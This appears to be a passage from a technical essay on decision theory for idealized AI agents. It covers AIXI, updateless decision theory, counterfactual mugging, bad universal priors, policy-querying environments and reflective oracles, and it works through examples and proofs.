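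### Ten boxes and a hostile predictor

AIXI's restriction also protects it from a problem that no other agent can avoid. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) divides an agent into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes decisions. The first part assigns probabilities to everything, including what the second part will decide, and never gives an option zero probability. It judges a decision bad if another decision would have led it to expect a higher reward.

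In a version with ten boxes, the agent may choose one. A predictor knows everything that the agent's belief-forming part knows, so it can work out the probability that part assigns to each choice. It puts a prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/10 and leaves the others empty. At least one box must qualify, because ten probabilities above 1/10 would add up to more than 1. The belief-forming part can work out where the prize is, but it is at least 90 per cent sure that the agent will choose another box. If the agent predictably chose the winning box, that box would have a high probability, and the prize would be in a different one. With *n* boxes, an agent must expect to choose an empty box with a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n*.

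AIXI avoids this result because an environment's reward for an action cannot depend on how likely AIXI thought it was to take that action. Hoang does not count this as a strength, citing the objection in *Embedded Agency* that a real agent is part of its world, where others can analyse it and exploit what they find.

The theorem does not show that choosing a policy is a mistake, because an updateless agent that can randomize would do as well as any agent can. The predictor never puts the prize in a box that the agent has more than a one in ten chance of choosing, so no policy finds the prize more often than that. An agent that always goes to the same box never finds it, while one that picks a box at random, and knows that it does, succeeds one time in ten. AIXI never gains by randomizing, because in its environments the value of a random policy is an average of the values of the fixed policies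 it mixes, and at least one of those does at least as well.

Hoang also proved a result about Newcomb's problem itself, for a predictor that has the same prior as the agent and more data. This predictor works out a probability that the agent will take one box, and puts the large prize in the opaque box with that probability. Let *p* be the agent's own probability that it will take one box, and *σ*² the variance it expects in the predictor's estimate, which measures how much more the predictor may know. If the transparent box holds *r* and the large prize is *R*, the agent should prefer to take one box exactly when

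*r*/*R* ≤ *σ*² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the left side is 0.001. If *p* is 1/2, taking one box is better when *σ* is above about 0.016, which means the predictor's estimate typically varies by more than about 1.6 percentage points around 50 per cent. If the predictor knows nothing that the agent doesn't, *σ* is zero and taking both boxes is better.

The formula makes the agent's choice depend on how well it can predict itself. AIXI's environments don't include *p*, because AIXI assigns probabilities only to percepts and treats its next action as a choice. Anyone applying AIXI to the problem would have to write the connection between the choice and the prize into the environment programs by hand.

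### How seven bits can decide whether to pay

Suppose someone extends AIXI's prior to environments that depend on the agent's policy, by giving the environment programs some way to consult that policy. An updateless agent with this prior could represent Omega, and whether the agent paid would depend on the lengths of the programs.

Say that one program describes the heads-world and another describes the tails-world, with prior weights *w*(heads) and *w*(tails). A policy of paying gains $10,000 × *w*(heads) and loses $100 × *w*(tails). The agent pays only if *w*(tails) is less than 100 times *w*(heads). Each bit by which the tails-world program is shorter doubles the ratio between the weights:

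| Tails-world program is shorter by | *w*(tails) ÷ *w*(heads) | Value of paying, per unit of *w*(heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | $9,900 |
| 6 bits | 64 | $3,600 |
| 7 bits | 128 | −$2,800 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | −$92,400 |

Seven bits are enough to encode one typed character. Which of the two programs is longer, and by how much, depends on how the world produces the coin toss and on the programming language that defines the prior, neither of which bears on the merits of Omega's offer. A larger reward raises the threshold only slowly. If Omega offered $1,000,000, the agent would still refuse when the tails-world program was 14 bits shorter.

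A seven-bit difference in program length hardly matters to an agent that only makes predictions. Suppose the shorter program gives each new observation a probability of only 1/2, while the longer one predicts every observation with certainty. After seven observations the two are equally likely, and after seventeen the longer one is about a thousand times as likely. In counterfactual mugging, observation can't correct the weights like this. If the two programs return the same percepts until the toss, nothing the agent sees before it favours either program. Seeing tails rules out the heads-world, but an updateless agent keeps using the original weights.

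The agent is better off if it has watched many earlier tosses of the same coin. Its policy can depend on that record, because the record is the same in the heads-world and the tails-world. If the record looks like that of a fair coin, the programs that continue it with heads have about the same total weight as those that continue it with tails, so the agent pays. The weights are about equal because predictions made with a universal prior converge on the true probabilities whenever those are computable, which is Solomonoff's main result. Program length causes the most trouble when the outcome is a single fact without precedent, such as a detail of how the world began.

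Garrabrant's inductors were an extreme case of the same problem, since they gave the true digit of pi so much weight that his agent refused to pay. The number of bits may also differ between agents. If two designers choose different programming languages, their updateless agents may permanently disagree about such bets, and agents with different priors can crash when they play Chicken.

### Universal priors that trap ordinary AIXI

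AIXI is more vulnerable to a bad prior than a pure predictor is, because its actions determine what it observes. A predictor's choice of programming language changes the number of mistakes it makes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no comparable guarantee holds for AIXI.

Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior, which can make AIXI follow almost any rule. The example starts with any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, and adds an environment called Hell. As long as the agent follows the policy, Hell returns the same percepts, with the same probabilities, as an ordinary universal mixture. If the agent ever departs from the policy, Hell returns a reward of 0 forever, the lowest on a scale from 0 to 1. The new prior gives Hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of *ε*/2, for some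 small *ε*. It is still universal because it gives every environment some weight.

If *ε* is 0.01, AIXI is 99 per cent sure that it is in Hell. While it presses left, Hell and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions, so nothing it sees can change this probability. Pressing right could earn a reward only if AIXI is not in Hell, so the expected reward from pressing right is below 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so, even if the right button would in fact give it the highest reward every time.

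In one of Leike and Hutter's cases, the agent earns a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. The dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI sticks to this policy and earns an average reward of 1/3, although random guessing would earn 1/2. AIXI escapes the dogma if it cares only about the next reward, because a threat of eternal punishment doesn't deter an agent that looks no further ahead.

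The bias is small in program length. With *ε* at 0.01, programs written for the original language need at most seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. The same arithmetic gives seven bits in counterfactual mugging. Seven bits amount to a factor of 128, which is enough to outweigh stakes of 100 to 1.

Another bad prior, the "indifference" prior, makes every policy equally good for an agent with a lifetime of *m* cycles. Each program in its language begins with *m* bits that scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All scramblings have equal weight, so on average the agent's actions don't affect what happens. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

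These results undermine the case for AIXI as the best possible agent. In 2003, Hutter called it the most intelligent unbiased agent possible and thought that it depended only slightly on the choice of language. One can score a policy by its average reward over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the weights come from its own prior. Under another universal prior, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, while a policy of doing nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest. Pareto optimality, a weaker standard, requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this standard because, for any policy, some environments reward it and punish every alternative.

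### The same prior without updating

By the earlier derivation, an updateless agent with the dogmatic prior would do exactly what AIXI does, because Hell responds only to actions the agent has taken. If someone forced either agent to press the right button once and a reward followed, that history would be impossible in Hell, so Hell would have no influence on what the agent did afterwards. AIXI is trapped because it never collects this evidence on its own.

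A policy-dependent version of Hell would constrain the updateless agent far more strongly, as Demski's Lizard World does. Suppose the sky is red in Hell and blue everywhere else. Hell gives a reward of 1 in every cycle to an agent whose policy is never to press the right button under a blue sky, and nothing to any other agent. With a prior weight of 99 per cent on Hell, an updateless agent that sees a blue sky still presses left, even if pressing right would earn 1 and pressing left would earn nothing.

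The remedies therefore differ. AIXI needs to explore more, and Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that does, called BayesExp. Whatever its language, its average performance eventually approaches the best possible from the situation its actions have led to. But BayesExp has to try things that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also end up in a trap where every action is equally bad, and count as performing optimally there. More exploration would not help the updateless agent under the blue sky, which already has all the evidence it needs. It would have to revise its prior, as an open-minded agent does, or start with a better one.

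Leike and Hutter regard the languages behind their bad priors as unnatural and suggest that the search for a natural language should exclude them, but nobody has found a way to define a natural language. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but he found that the ranking he sought does not exist. One could instead require that short programs translate between the chosen language and some reference language. One would still have to choose the reference language, and even a strict limit on the length of the translation would probably allow the seven bits that decide whether to pay Omega.

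## What goes wrong when AIXI's environments can query the policy

AIXI can't represent Omega because its environment programs read only the actions the agent has actually taken. Alex Appel, posting as Diffractor, tried to lift this restriction and build a version of AIXI that follows UDT. Appel didn't publish the algorithm because too much was wrong with it, but did describe the obstacles to proving that it worked. Some of the difficulty comes from programs that make the same query to the policy twice. Appel also thought the usual proof couldn't show that a better kind of oracle exists, but this seems to rest on a mathematical mistake.

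### Programs that can ask questions

In Diffractor's construction, a policy takes a string of observations and returns a probability for each action. An environment program takes the observations so far and returns probabilities for the next observation. While it runs, the program can query the policy on any string, including strings the agent will never see. If the policy randomizes on that string, the program receives one action drawn from the policy's probabilities.

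A program for counterfactual mugging is now easy to write. If the coin lands heads, the program queries the policy on the string "tails, and Omega asks for $100" and pays out only if the policy would hand over the money.

Diffractor's strings leave out the agent's past actions, which AIXI's histories include, because an agent that sees what it did can treat that as an observation. This lets the construction also cover agents that don't know what they did and agents that see what they would have done in a situation that never arose.

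If every program halts, the value of a policy is easy to define. It is the average reward the programs produce when the policy answers their queries, weighted by each program's prior. Finding the policy with the highest value is much harder.

### One agent as many players

Diffractor described the search for the best policy as a game with infinitely many players, one for each observation string. Each player picks the action for its own string, so together they pick a deterministic policy. They all receive the same payoff, the policy's expected reward over all the environments.

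The best policy must be a Nash equilibrium, because if one player could raise the payoff by changing its action, the result would be a better policy. But an equilibrium need not be the best policy. Suppose a program asks the policy about two strings and pays according to a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it:

| | Second string: stag | Second string: rabbit |
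|---|---|---|
| First string: stag | 4 | 1 |
| First string: rabbit | 1 | 2 |

"Rabbit on both" pays 2 and "stag on both" pays 4, but neither player has a reason to leave "rabbit on both", because the payoff falls to 1 if only one switches to stag. A player who thinks the other will choose stag with probability *s* expects 1 + 3*s* from stag and 2 − *s* from rabbit, so it chooses stag only if *s* is above 1/4. There is also an equilibrium in which each player chooses stag with probability 1/4. Its average payoff is 1.75, less than in either of the other two equilibria.

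As with Dai's numbered copies, UDT1.1 avoids the trap by comparing whole policies and picks the 4, while UDT1 can remain stuck at 2.

Comparing whole policies soon becomes impractical. Diffractor's example is MAX-3-SAT, a standard computer science problem in which yes-or-no variables must be set to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause rules out one combination of values for three of the variables. Omega can turn this into a decision problem by having a different hypothetical version of the agent set each variable. Some of these versions may have seen far more than others.

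The players can get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse than guessing. Suppose Omega asks the policy for a yes or no on three strings, then picks one of four patterns at random (yes-yes-yes, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes or yes-yes-no) and pays 1 unless the answers match it. Always answering yes matches one pattern and earns 0.75 on average. If any one player changes its answer, the policy matches another pattern and still earns 0.75. At least two players have to change at once to earn 1. Answering each question by a coin toss would earn 0.875 on average.

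In larger problems of this kind, every equilibrium in which players don't randomize satisfies at least three quarters of the clauses. Any one of the three players in an unsatisfied clause could satisfy it by changing their answer. In equilibrium, a player's change must break at least as many clauses as it satisfies. Each satisfied clause can be broken by at most one player's change, so there must be at least three satisfied clauses for every unsatisfied one.

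Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, studied such problems as games with a single player who forgets, partly because an agent may act both in the real world and in someone's simulation of it, and the real agent doesn't know what the simulated one saw. They showed that deciding whether any plan reaches a given expected payoff is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless one exists for a large family of problems widely believed to have none. This holds even for games of at most four moves, including chance moves, with two actions at each decision. Omega's game with the three strings has this form.

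AIXI is incomputable, so computational hardness alone doesn't rule out an idealized agent that searches every finite case. But the tool that lets an agent reason about programs that query the agent leads it only to an equilibrium.

### Asking the same question twice

Diffractor's simplest example of a failure is an environment that lasts one turn. It asks the policy about the same string twice and pays 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Suppose the policy chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Both answers are A with probability *p*² and both are B with probability (1 − *p*)², so the expected reward is *p*² + (1 − *p*)²:

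| Probability of A | Reward if each question gets a fresh draw | Reward if the policy is drawn once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Always choosing A and always choosing B are both worth 1. In ordinary game theory, a player who randomizes between two actions of equal value gets that value, whatever the probabilities. Here randomizing lowers the value, because the program receives a new random draw each time it queries the policy. UDT can therefore no longer be described as a game among players who each pick one action.

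The coin toss is an equilibrium under only one of the two definitions that Tewolde and colleagues compare. Under the causal decision theory definition, a policy is an equilibrium if the agent would not want to change one answer while the other stayed the same. If the other answer is a coin toss, A and B both match it half the time, so the agent has no reason to change, and the worst possible policy counts as an equilibrium. The evidential decision theory definition assumes that any change applies to both answers, so the agent would switch to always choosing A and earn 1.

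Diffractor's remedy is to draw one deterministic policy and use it to answer every query. An agent that randomizes may not know what it will do, but it should expect to do the same thing in every identical situation. Using a single draw can also lower the reward. If the program gave a reward of 1 when the answers differed, fresh draws could get an expected reward of up to 0.5, while a single draw would always get 0.

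Whether a single draw is the right model therefore depends on where the randomness comes from. Tewolde and colleagues describe a recommendation system that runs on many phones that don't communicate with each other. It learns most if different phones try different content, so each phone needs its own random choice. A deterministic policy can still represent this if each phone's random bits are treated as part of what it observes. A predictor that reruns the agent's program with the same bits should then get the same answer.

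### Why reflective oracles give fresh answers

Diffractor's programs got fresh draws because of the device that lets agents and environments reason about one another. If the agent runs an environment program to see what would happen, and that program runs the agent to see what it would do, neither ever finishes. An ordinary halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether a program will stop. It doesn't help here because it can't in general answer questions about programs that consult it.

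In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) defined an oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult it. A program asks the oracle whether some program *M*, which may toss coins and consult the same oracle, returns 1 with a probability above *p*. The oracle answers 1 if the probability is above *p* and 0 if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

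The last rule, which lets the oracle randomize when the probability equals the threshold, avoids contradictions. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether the program's own probability of returning 1 is above 0.5, then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program also returns 1 half the time. Its probability of returning 1 is then exactly 0.5, so the oracle is allowed to randomize.

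An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with utilities *u*(0) and *u*(1) on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that returns 1 with probability (*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If action 1 is worth 0.8 and action 0 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the agent's choice random too. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium against one another.

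The oracle's definition treats any two calls as independent, even if both contain the same question. This suits games between separate players, because a Nash equilibrium requires them to randomize independently. It also means that a list of probabilities, one for each question, fully describes an oracle, which makes it easier to prove that an oracle exists. But when an environment queries the oracle about the same agent twice, it gets two independent answers.

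A reflective oracle also doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it, so one of them leads to "rabbit on both". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) describes a reflective oracle as selecting one consistent set of beliefs that all the players know. Whoever specifies the oracle therefore decides which equilibrium the agent's many selves will reach.

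The environment that queries the policy twice has three solutions of this kind. Suppose the agent treats one answer as its choice and expects the other to be A with probability *q*. Choosing A is then worth *q*, and choosing B 1 − *q*. If *q* is above 1/2, the agent always chooses A, so *q* must be 1 to be consistent. If *q* is below 1/2, the agent always chooses B, so *q* must be 0. If *q* is exactly 1/2, the agent may toss a fair coin, which matches its expectation and earns 0.5 on average.

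### Storing the answers

A program can't begin by drawing a complete deterministic policy, because there are infinitely many strings and the draw would probably take infinite information to write down. Diffractor considered drawing answers only when a program queries them. The first time the program queries a string, it samples an answer from the policy, stores it, and reuses it whenever it queries that string again. This fixes the example with two queries within a single run.

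The agent asks the oracle for the next observation instead of running the environment programs, because some of them never halt and no general method can identify which ones to leave out. For this purpose, Fallenstein and colleagues use a stronger version of their definition, which covers programs that might not halt. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

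This gives the agent an observation but not the answers the program stored while producing it. Suppose the program queries the policy about a string on the first turn and happens to get A. If it queries the same string on the second turn without a record of that answer, it may get B. Diffractor found that the oracle can recover the stored answers if the space they take up on each turn has a computable limit. The agent can then pass the record to the next turn.

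There is no such limit for a program that, with positive probability, asks infinitely many questions on one turn and never halts. One example is a program that spends its first turn asking about every string in order. The oracle still assigns it an observation, so the agent goes on to a second turn, but by then the program has no finite record of its questions. Diffractor knew of no way to guarantee that the policy's answers on later turns would agree with its earlier ones.

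### A problem with no best policy

If an environment can query the policy infinitely many times, there may be no optimal policy, even among policies that never randomize. For example, an environment could number all the observation strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, and query the policy on each in turn until it finds the first one, *n*, on which the policy plays B. It then gives a reward of 1 − 1/*n*. If the policy never plays B, the search goes on forever and the agent gets no reward.

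| First string on which the policy plays B | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |
| None | 0 |

No policy is best, because a policy that plays its first B one string later always earns more. Rewards can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, and randomizing doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. There are still infinitely many equilibria. For example, if the policy plays B only on string 10, no single player can improve the result. Player 10 would cause an endless search by changing to A, and an earlier player would lower the reward by changing to B.

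AIXI's usual environments don't have this problem. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that an optimal policy exists if the numbers of actions and observations are finite and rewards in the distant future count for little enough. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) notes that there is also always an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. The proof relies on two facts. First, any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy, meaning that the action for each history eventually stops changing. Second, if two policies agree on all but very long histories, their values are close, because they act differently only in the distant future, when rewards count for little.

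The search for a first B violates the second condition. On the first 999 strings, a policy that plays B only on string 1,000 agrees with one that never plays B, but it earns a reward of 0.999 instead of 0. As the first B moves later, the policies converge to the one that never plays B and their rewards approach 1, but the limiting policy earns 0.

An ordinary agent can face a similar problem if it doesn't discount the future. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that should take a particular action at some point but always does better by waiting one more step. Requiring the agent's utility to vary continuously rules this out, and discounting has a similar effect. In an environment that Lattimore and Hutter describe, an agent that waits *t* steps gets a reward of (*t* + 1)/(*t* + 2). If it discounts by 10 per cent per step, it does best to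 wait two steps, for a discounted reward of about 0.61.

Discounting doesn't help when the environment searches for the first string on which the agent would choose B, because a string's number doesn't affect when the reward arrives. The agent may live for only one turn and receive its reward at once. The environment can still query the agent's policy on a thousand other strings that the agent never sees.

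In practice, an agent could settle for a nearly optimal policy. In a broad prior, this environment would have only a small weight *w*, so a policy whose first B is on string *n* loses at most *w*/*n* because of it. But the agent would then need a rule for how much loss to accept.

The result also depends on how the oracle treats a search that never ends, because a reflective oracle may assign any result to a program that never halts. If it treated the endless search as giving a reward of 1, never playing B would become the best policy, although the program would never give any reward.

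### Whether a better oracle exists

To make the policy's answers consistent, Diffractor proposed an oracle that would draw one complete list of answers at the start instead of answering each query separately. This list, called a sample, assigns 0 or 1 to every program. All programs would use the same sample, so an environment that queried the oracle about the same program twice would get the same answer.

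The oracle must draw samples so that, for any program *M*, the probability that a sample assigns 0 to *M* equals the probability that *M* returns 0 when it consults a sample drawn in this way. A set of probabilities with this property is a fixed point, because running the programs with samples drawn using these probabilities gives the same probabilities back.

Proofs that such fixed points exist usually rely on Kakutani's theorem, which requires the space of candidates to be compact. Roughly, this means that every infinite sequence in the space has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. Diffractor identified the samples with the numbers from 0 to 1 and claimed that the space of probability distributions over those numbers isn't compact under any natural definition of closeness. Commenters asked about undefined terms but didn't correct this claim.

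Diffractor's claim seems to be wrong. By a standard theorem, the space of distributions over any compact metric space, such as the interval from 0 to 1, is itself compact in the weak topology. In this topology, distributions converge if the average of every continuous function converges. For example, the distributions that put all the probability on 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on converge to the one that puts it all on 0. They don't converge under a stricter definition of closeness, which compares the probabilities of all events at once, and under that definition Diffractor's claim would be right.

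Diffractor also considered allowing only computable samples, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The claim does hold for distributions over the natural numbers. If all the probability is on 1, then on 2, then on 3, and so on, it eventually moves past every number, so the sequence has no limit among distributions over the natural numbers.

There is no need to turn samples into numbers. A sample is an infinite list of zeros and ones, and two samples are close if they agree on a long stretch at the beginning of the list. The space of all such lists is compact, so the distributions over it are compact too. If every program is certain to halt whatever the sample contains, the rest of the proof goes through:

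1. Take any distribution *D* over samples, and work out the probability that each program returns 0 when it consults a sample drawn from *D*.
2. Collect every distribution whose samples assign each program 0 with exactly that probability. There is at least one, because one can draw the entry for each program independently.
3. Any mixture of two distributions in the collection is also in it, so the collection is convex, as the theorem requires.
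4. A program that is certain to halt almost never needs more than a limited number of entries from the sample. A small change in *D* therefore changes its probability of returning 0 only slightly. This gives the collection the continuity that the theorem requires, known as a closed graph.
5. By Kakutani's theorem, in the version that covers infinitely many dimensions, some *D* belongs to its own collection. Its samples match what the programs do.

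Fallenstein and colleagues used the same theorem to prove that ordinary reflective oracles exist.

Programs that may not halt need a weaker condition. A program that never halts returns 0 with probability zero and 1 with probability zero, but every sample must assign it 0 or 1, so the probabilities can't both match. Counting an endless run as a 1 removes this contradiction but breaks the fourth step. For example, one such program reads through the sample until it finds a 0 and then returns 0. It returns 0 however late the first 0 comes, but runs forever if there is none, so its result jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit, like the reward in the search for a first B.

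One can instead use the solution from reflective oracles. The sample should assign 0 to a program at least as often as the program returns 0, and 1 at least as often as it returns 1. The oracle may divide the remaining probability in any way. These lower bounds still hold in the limit when a sequence of distributions converges, so the proof works again. The proof doesn't show whether any distribution satisfies Diffractor's original condition for programs that may not halt.

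Diffractor also concluded that an earlier result about oracles and correlated equilibria was wrong except when there are finitely many players and moves. The error arose because nobody had checked compactness. The result is probably the one in *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, which already covers only a finite set of programs that halt. The same compactness argument should extend it to infinitely many programs if each question has finitely many possible answers and depends on finitely many other entries.

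### What existence would leave open

A distribution can satisfy Diffractor's condition and still be wrong about a program every time. For example, a program might look up its own entry in the sample and return the opposite. The condition requires its entry to be 0 half the time. The program then also returns 0 half the time, so the probabilities match, but its output differs from its entry in every sample.

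The condition also doesn't connect the entries of different programs. If a predictor's program imitates the agent by looking up the agent's entry in the sample and returning it, the predictor's entry must be A as often as the agent's, but the two entries can still differ in any one sample. If both are A half the time and independent, an environment that compares them finds a match only half the time. This is the same failure that originally arose from querying one program twice, but it now affects two programs that behave identically.

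Jessica Taylor and five others had run into a related difficulty at a workshop in May 2015. According to the *MIRIx Stanford report*, they also tried replacing a reflective oracle with a distribution over deterministic oracles. Agents using this distribution played what the report calls a joint Nash equilibrium, in which each player accounts for correlations among the other players' actions but ignores correlations between those actions and its own.

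This can give an agent's many selves the worst possible outcome. Suppose two of them receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Half the time the oracle makes the first choose A and the second B, and half the time it does the reverse. Each self sees that the other chooses A half the time and concludes that its own choice makes no difference. Neither has a reason to change, so this is a joint Nash equilibrium, though they never match and always get 0. Independent coin tosses would earn them 0.5 on average.

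*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* avoids this result by requiring each answer to be correct given that the oracle has given it. A self assigned A by the oracle can then infer that the other will play B, and would rather play B too, so the bad arrangement is no longer an equilibrium. The players now reach correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal assigns each an action and nobody gains by deviating. In the stag hunt, the agent may still miss the payoff of 4 from "stag on both", because these equilibria include "rabbit on both" and a shared coin toss between the two, which has an average payoff of 3.

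Another design has the agent ask what to expect if it takes each action, as evidential decision theory recommends. An agent certain it will take $5 can't work out what to expect from taking $10, because it gives that action a probability of zero. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* deals with this by considering nearby distributions in which every answer has at least a small probability. Taking $10 pays more in those distributions, so the agent takes it. The proof covers a finite set of programs.

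A comment on that post describes how the method can fail when one self acts after another. The first self can take a reward of 0 or pass control to the second, which can take 1/2 or 1. In one equilibrium, the first passes control and the second always takes 1/2, because it expects that if it took 1, the first would have been more likely to take 0. The first self never takes 0 in the equilibrium, but it sometimes does in the nearby distributions, and more often when the second takes 1. The agent therefore gives up half its reward because of a threat from its own earlier self, which would gain nothing by carrying it out. Diffractor had described UDT as a game with a shared payoff, and the commenter called this failure a serious problem for such games.

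One could instead build the choice of equilibrium into the oracle. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle chosen so that no other outcome it could produce would make one player better off without making another worse off. In a finite game with a shared payoff, this means choosing the best equilibrium, so in the stag hunt both selves would hunt the stag.

The guarantee is weaker when an agent has infinitely many observation strings, and so infinitely many selves. The oracle then only has to be a limit of oracles that choose well, and a limit of good choices can be a bad one. In one example with an endless chain of players, the first player to return 1 is further along the chain with each better oracle, and in the limit no player returns 1. In the search for a first B, the policies likewise converge to never playing B, which yields no reward.

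## Which versions of AIXI include the agent in its world, and how they decide

Appel wanted environments to depend on everything the agent's policy would do. Other researchers had the more modest aim of letting AIXI reason about worlds that contain AIXI itself. They have built agents that can predict their equals, predict themselves or cooperate with a copy. But all these agents choose each action based on what they have observed, so they generally keep the $100 when Omega's coin lands tails. An agent needs a different way of updating in order to pay, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Appel, provides one.

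### Agents that can reason about their equals

AIXI assumes that a program produces its environment, but no program can compute AIXI's choices, so AIXI does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI's choices are not even limit-computable, but that a version that only has to come close to the best possible reward has limit-computable choices.

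*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing opponent to the prior does not solve the problem. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each chooses the best policy given that list. If Bob's actual policy is missing from Alice's list, she can add it. But this changes her beliefs and perhaps her own policy, which may then be missing from Bob's list. If he adds it, his policy may change too. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Solving it requires lists that already contain the best policies for agents who use those lists.

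In *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) gave every environment program access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult it. Their agent, reflective AIXI, needs only the same oracle to make its own choices, so its prior includes worlds that contain agents like itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has a randomized procedure that gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. Nobody has shown this for AIXI itself. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

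Reflective AIXI can predict a copy of itself, but it still defects against the copy in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents with which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles follow causal decision theory. Such an agent imagines changing its own output while everything else, including the output of any copy, stays the same. Reflective AIXI evaluates its actions in the same way. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability *c*, the expected payoff is 3*c* for cooperating and 1 + 4*c* for defecting. Defecting is better whatever *c* is, so both agents defect and each gets 1.

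It also refuses to pay Omega. An environment program can now represent Omega, because it can use the oracle to find out what the agent's program does after tails. But the agent treats the oracle's answer as a fixed fact about the world, so refusing, judged before the toss, is better by $50 whatever Omega predicted, just as for ordinary AIXI. In Appel's construction, the environment queried whichever policy the agent was considering, so the answer changed with the policy.

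### Evidence from actions and evidence from policies

An agent that is part of its world can also treat its own choices as evidence about that world. Everitt and colleagues worked out how to do this over a series of decisions. They suppose that the world has a hidden state, such as a predictor's forecast, which may influence both what the agent does and what it observes. The agent must estimate what will follow each action, and it can do so by three rules:

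- Sequential causal decision theory judges the hidden state by the history alone.
- Action-evidential decision theory also counts the agent's next action as evidence.
- Policy-evidential decision theory counts everything the agent plans to do from now on.

There is only one causal rule because, if the agent merely imagines intervening on its later actions, it learns nothing about the hidden state.

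The two evidential rules can disagree. Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it doesn't, it may later meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it. Both evidential agents would refuse, because petting the kitten is a sign of infection. The policy-evidential agent takes its plan to refuse as a sign that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. The causal agent sees the doctor and would pet the kitten, because petting is pleasant and does no harm.

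The LessWrong post *coherent care* describes UDT as the evidential standard applied to policies instead of actions. The policy-evidential rule also evaluates policies, but unlike UDT, it conditions on the agent's history. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once either evidential agent has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it takes both boxes. Both foresee this and avoid looking. An updateless agent can look safely because its policy is to take one box whatever it sees.

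The definitions also imply that all three agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. After the coin lands tails, the agent loses $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses in every history that is still possible.

The policy-evidential agent would give the same answer even if it chose its plan before the toss, because it treats a plan as evidence only through the actions that actually occur in a history. Suppose Omega is equally likely to have predicted payment or refusal. If the coin lands heads, the agent never gets to pay or refuse, so its plan for tails is no evidence about the prediction. It therefore expects $5,000 after heads under either plan, and refusing saves $100 after tails. UDT requires *M* to connect the prediction to what the agent would have done, but this model includes only the actions the agent actually takes.

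The rules compare as follows, if the updateless agent's *M* makes that connection:

| Rule | Newcomb's problem | After looking into the box | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Action-evidential | One box | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Policy-evidential | One box | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Updateless | One box | One box | Pay |

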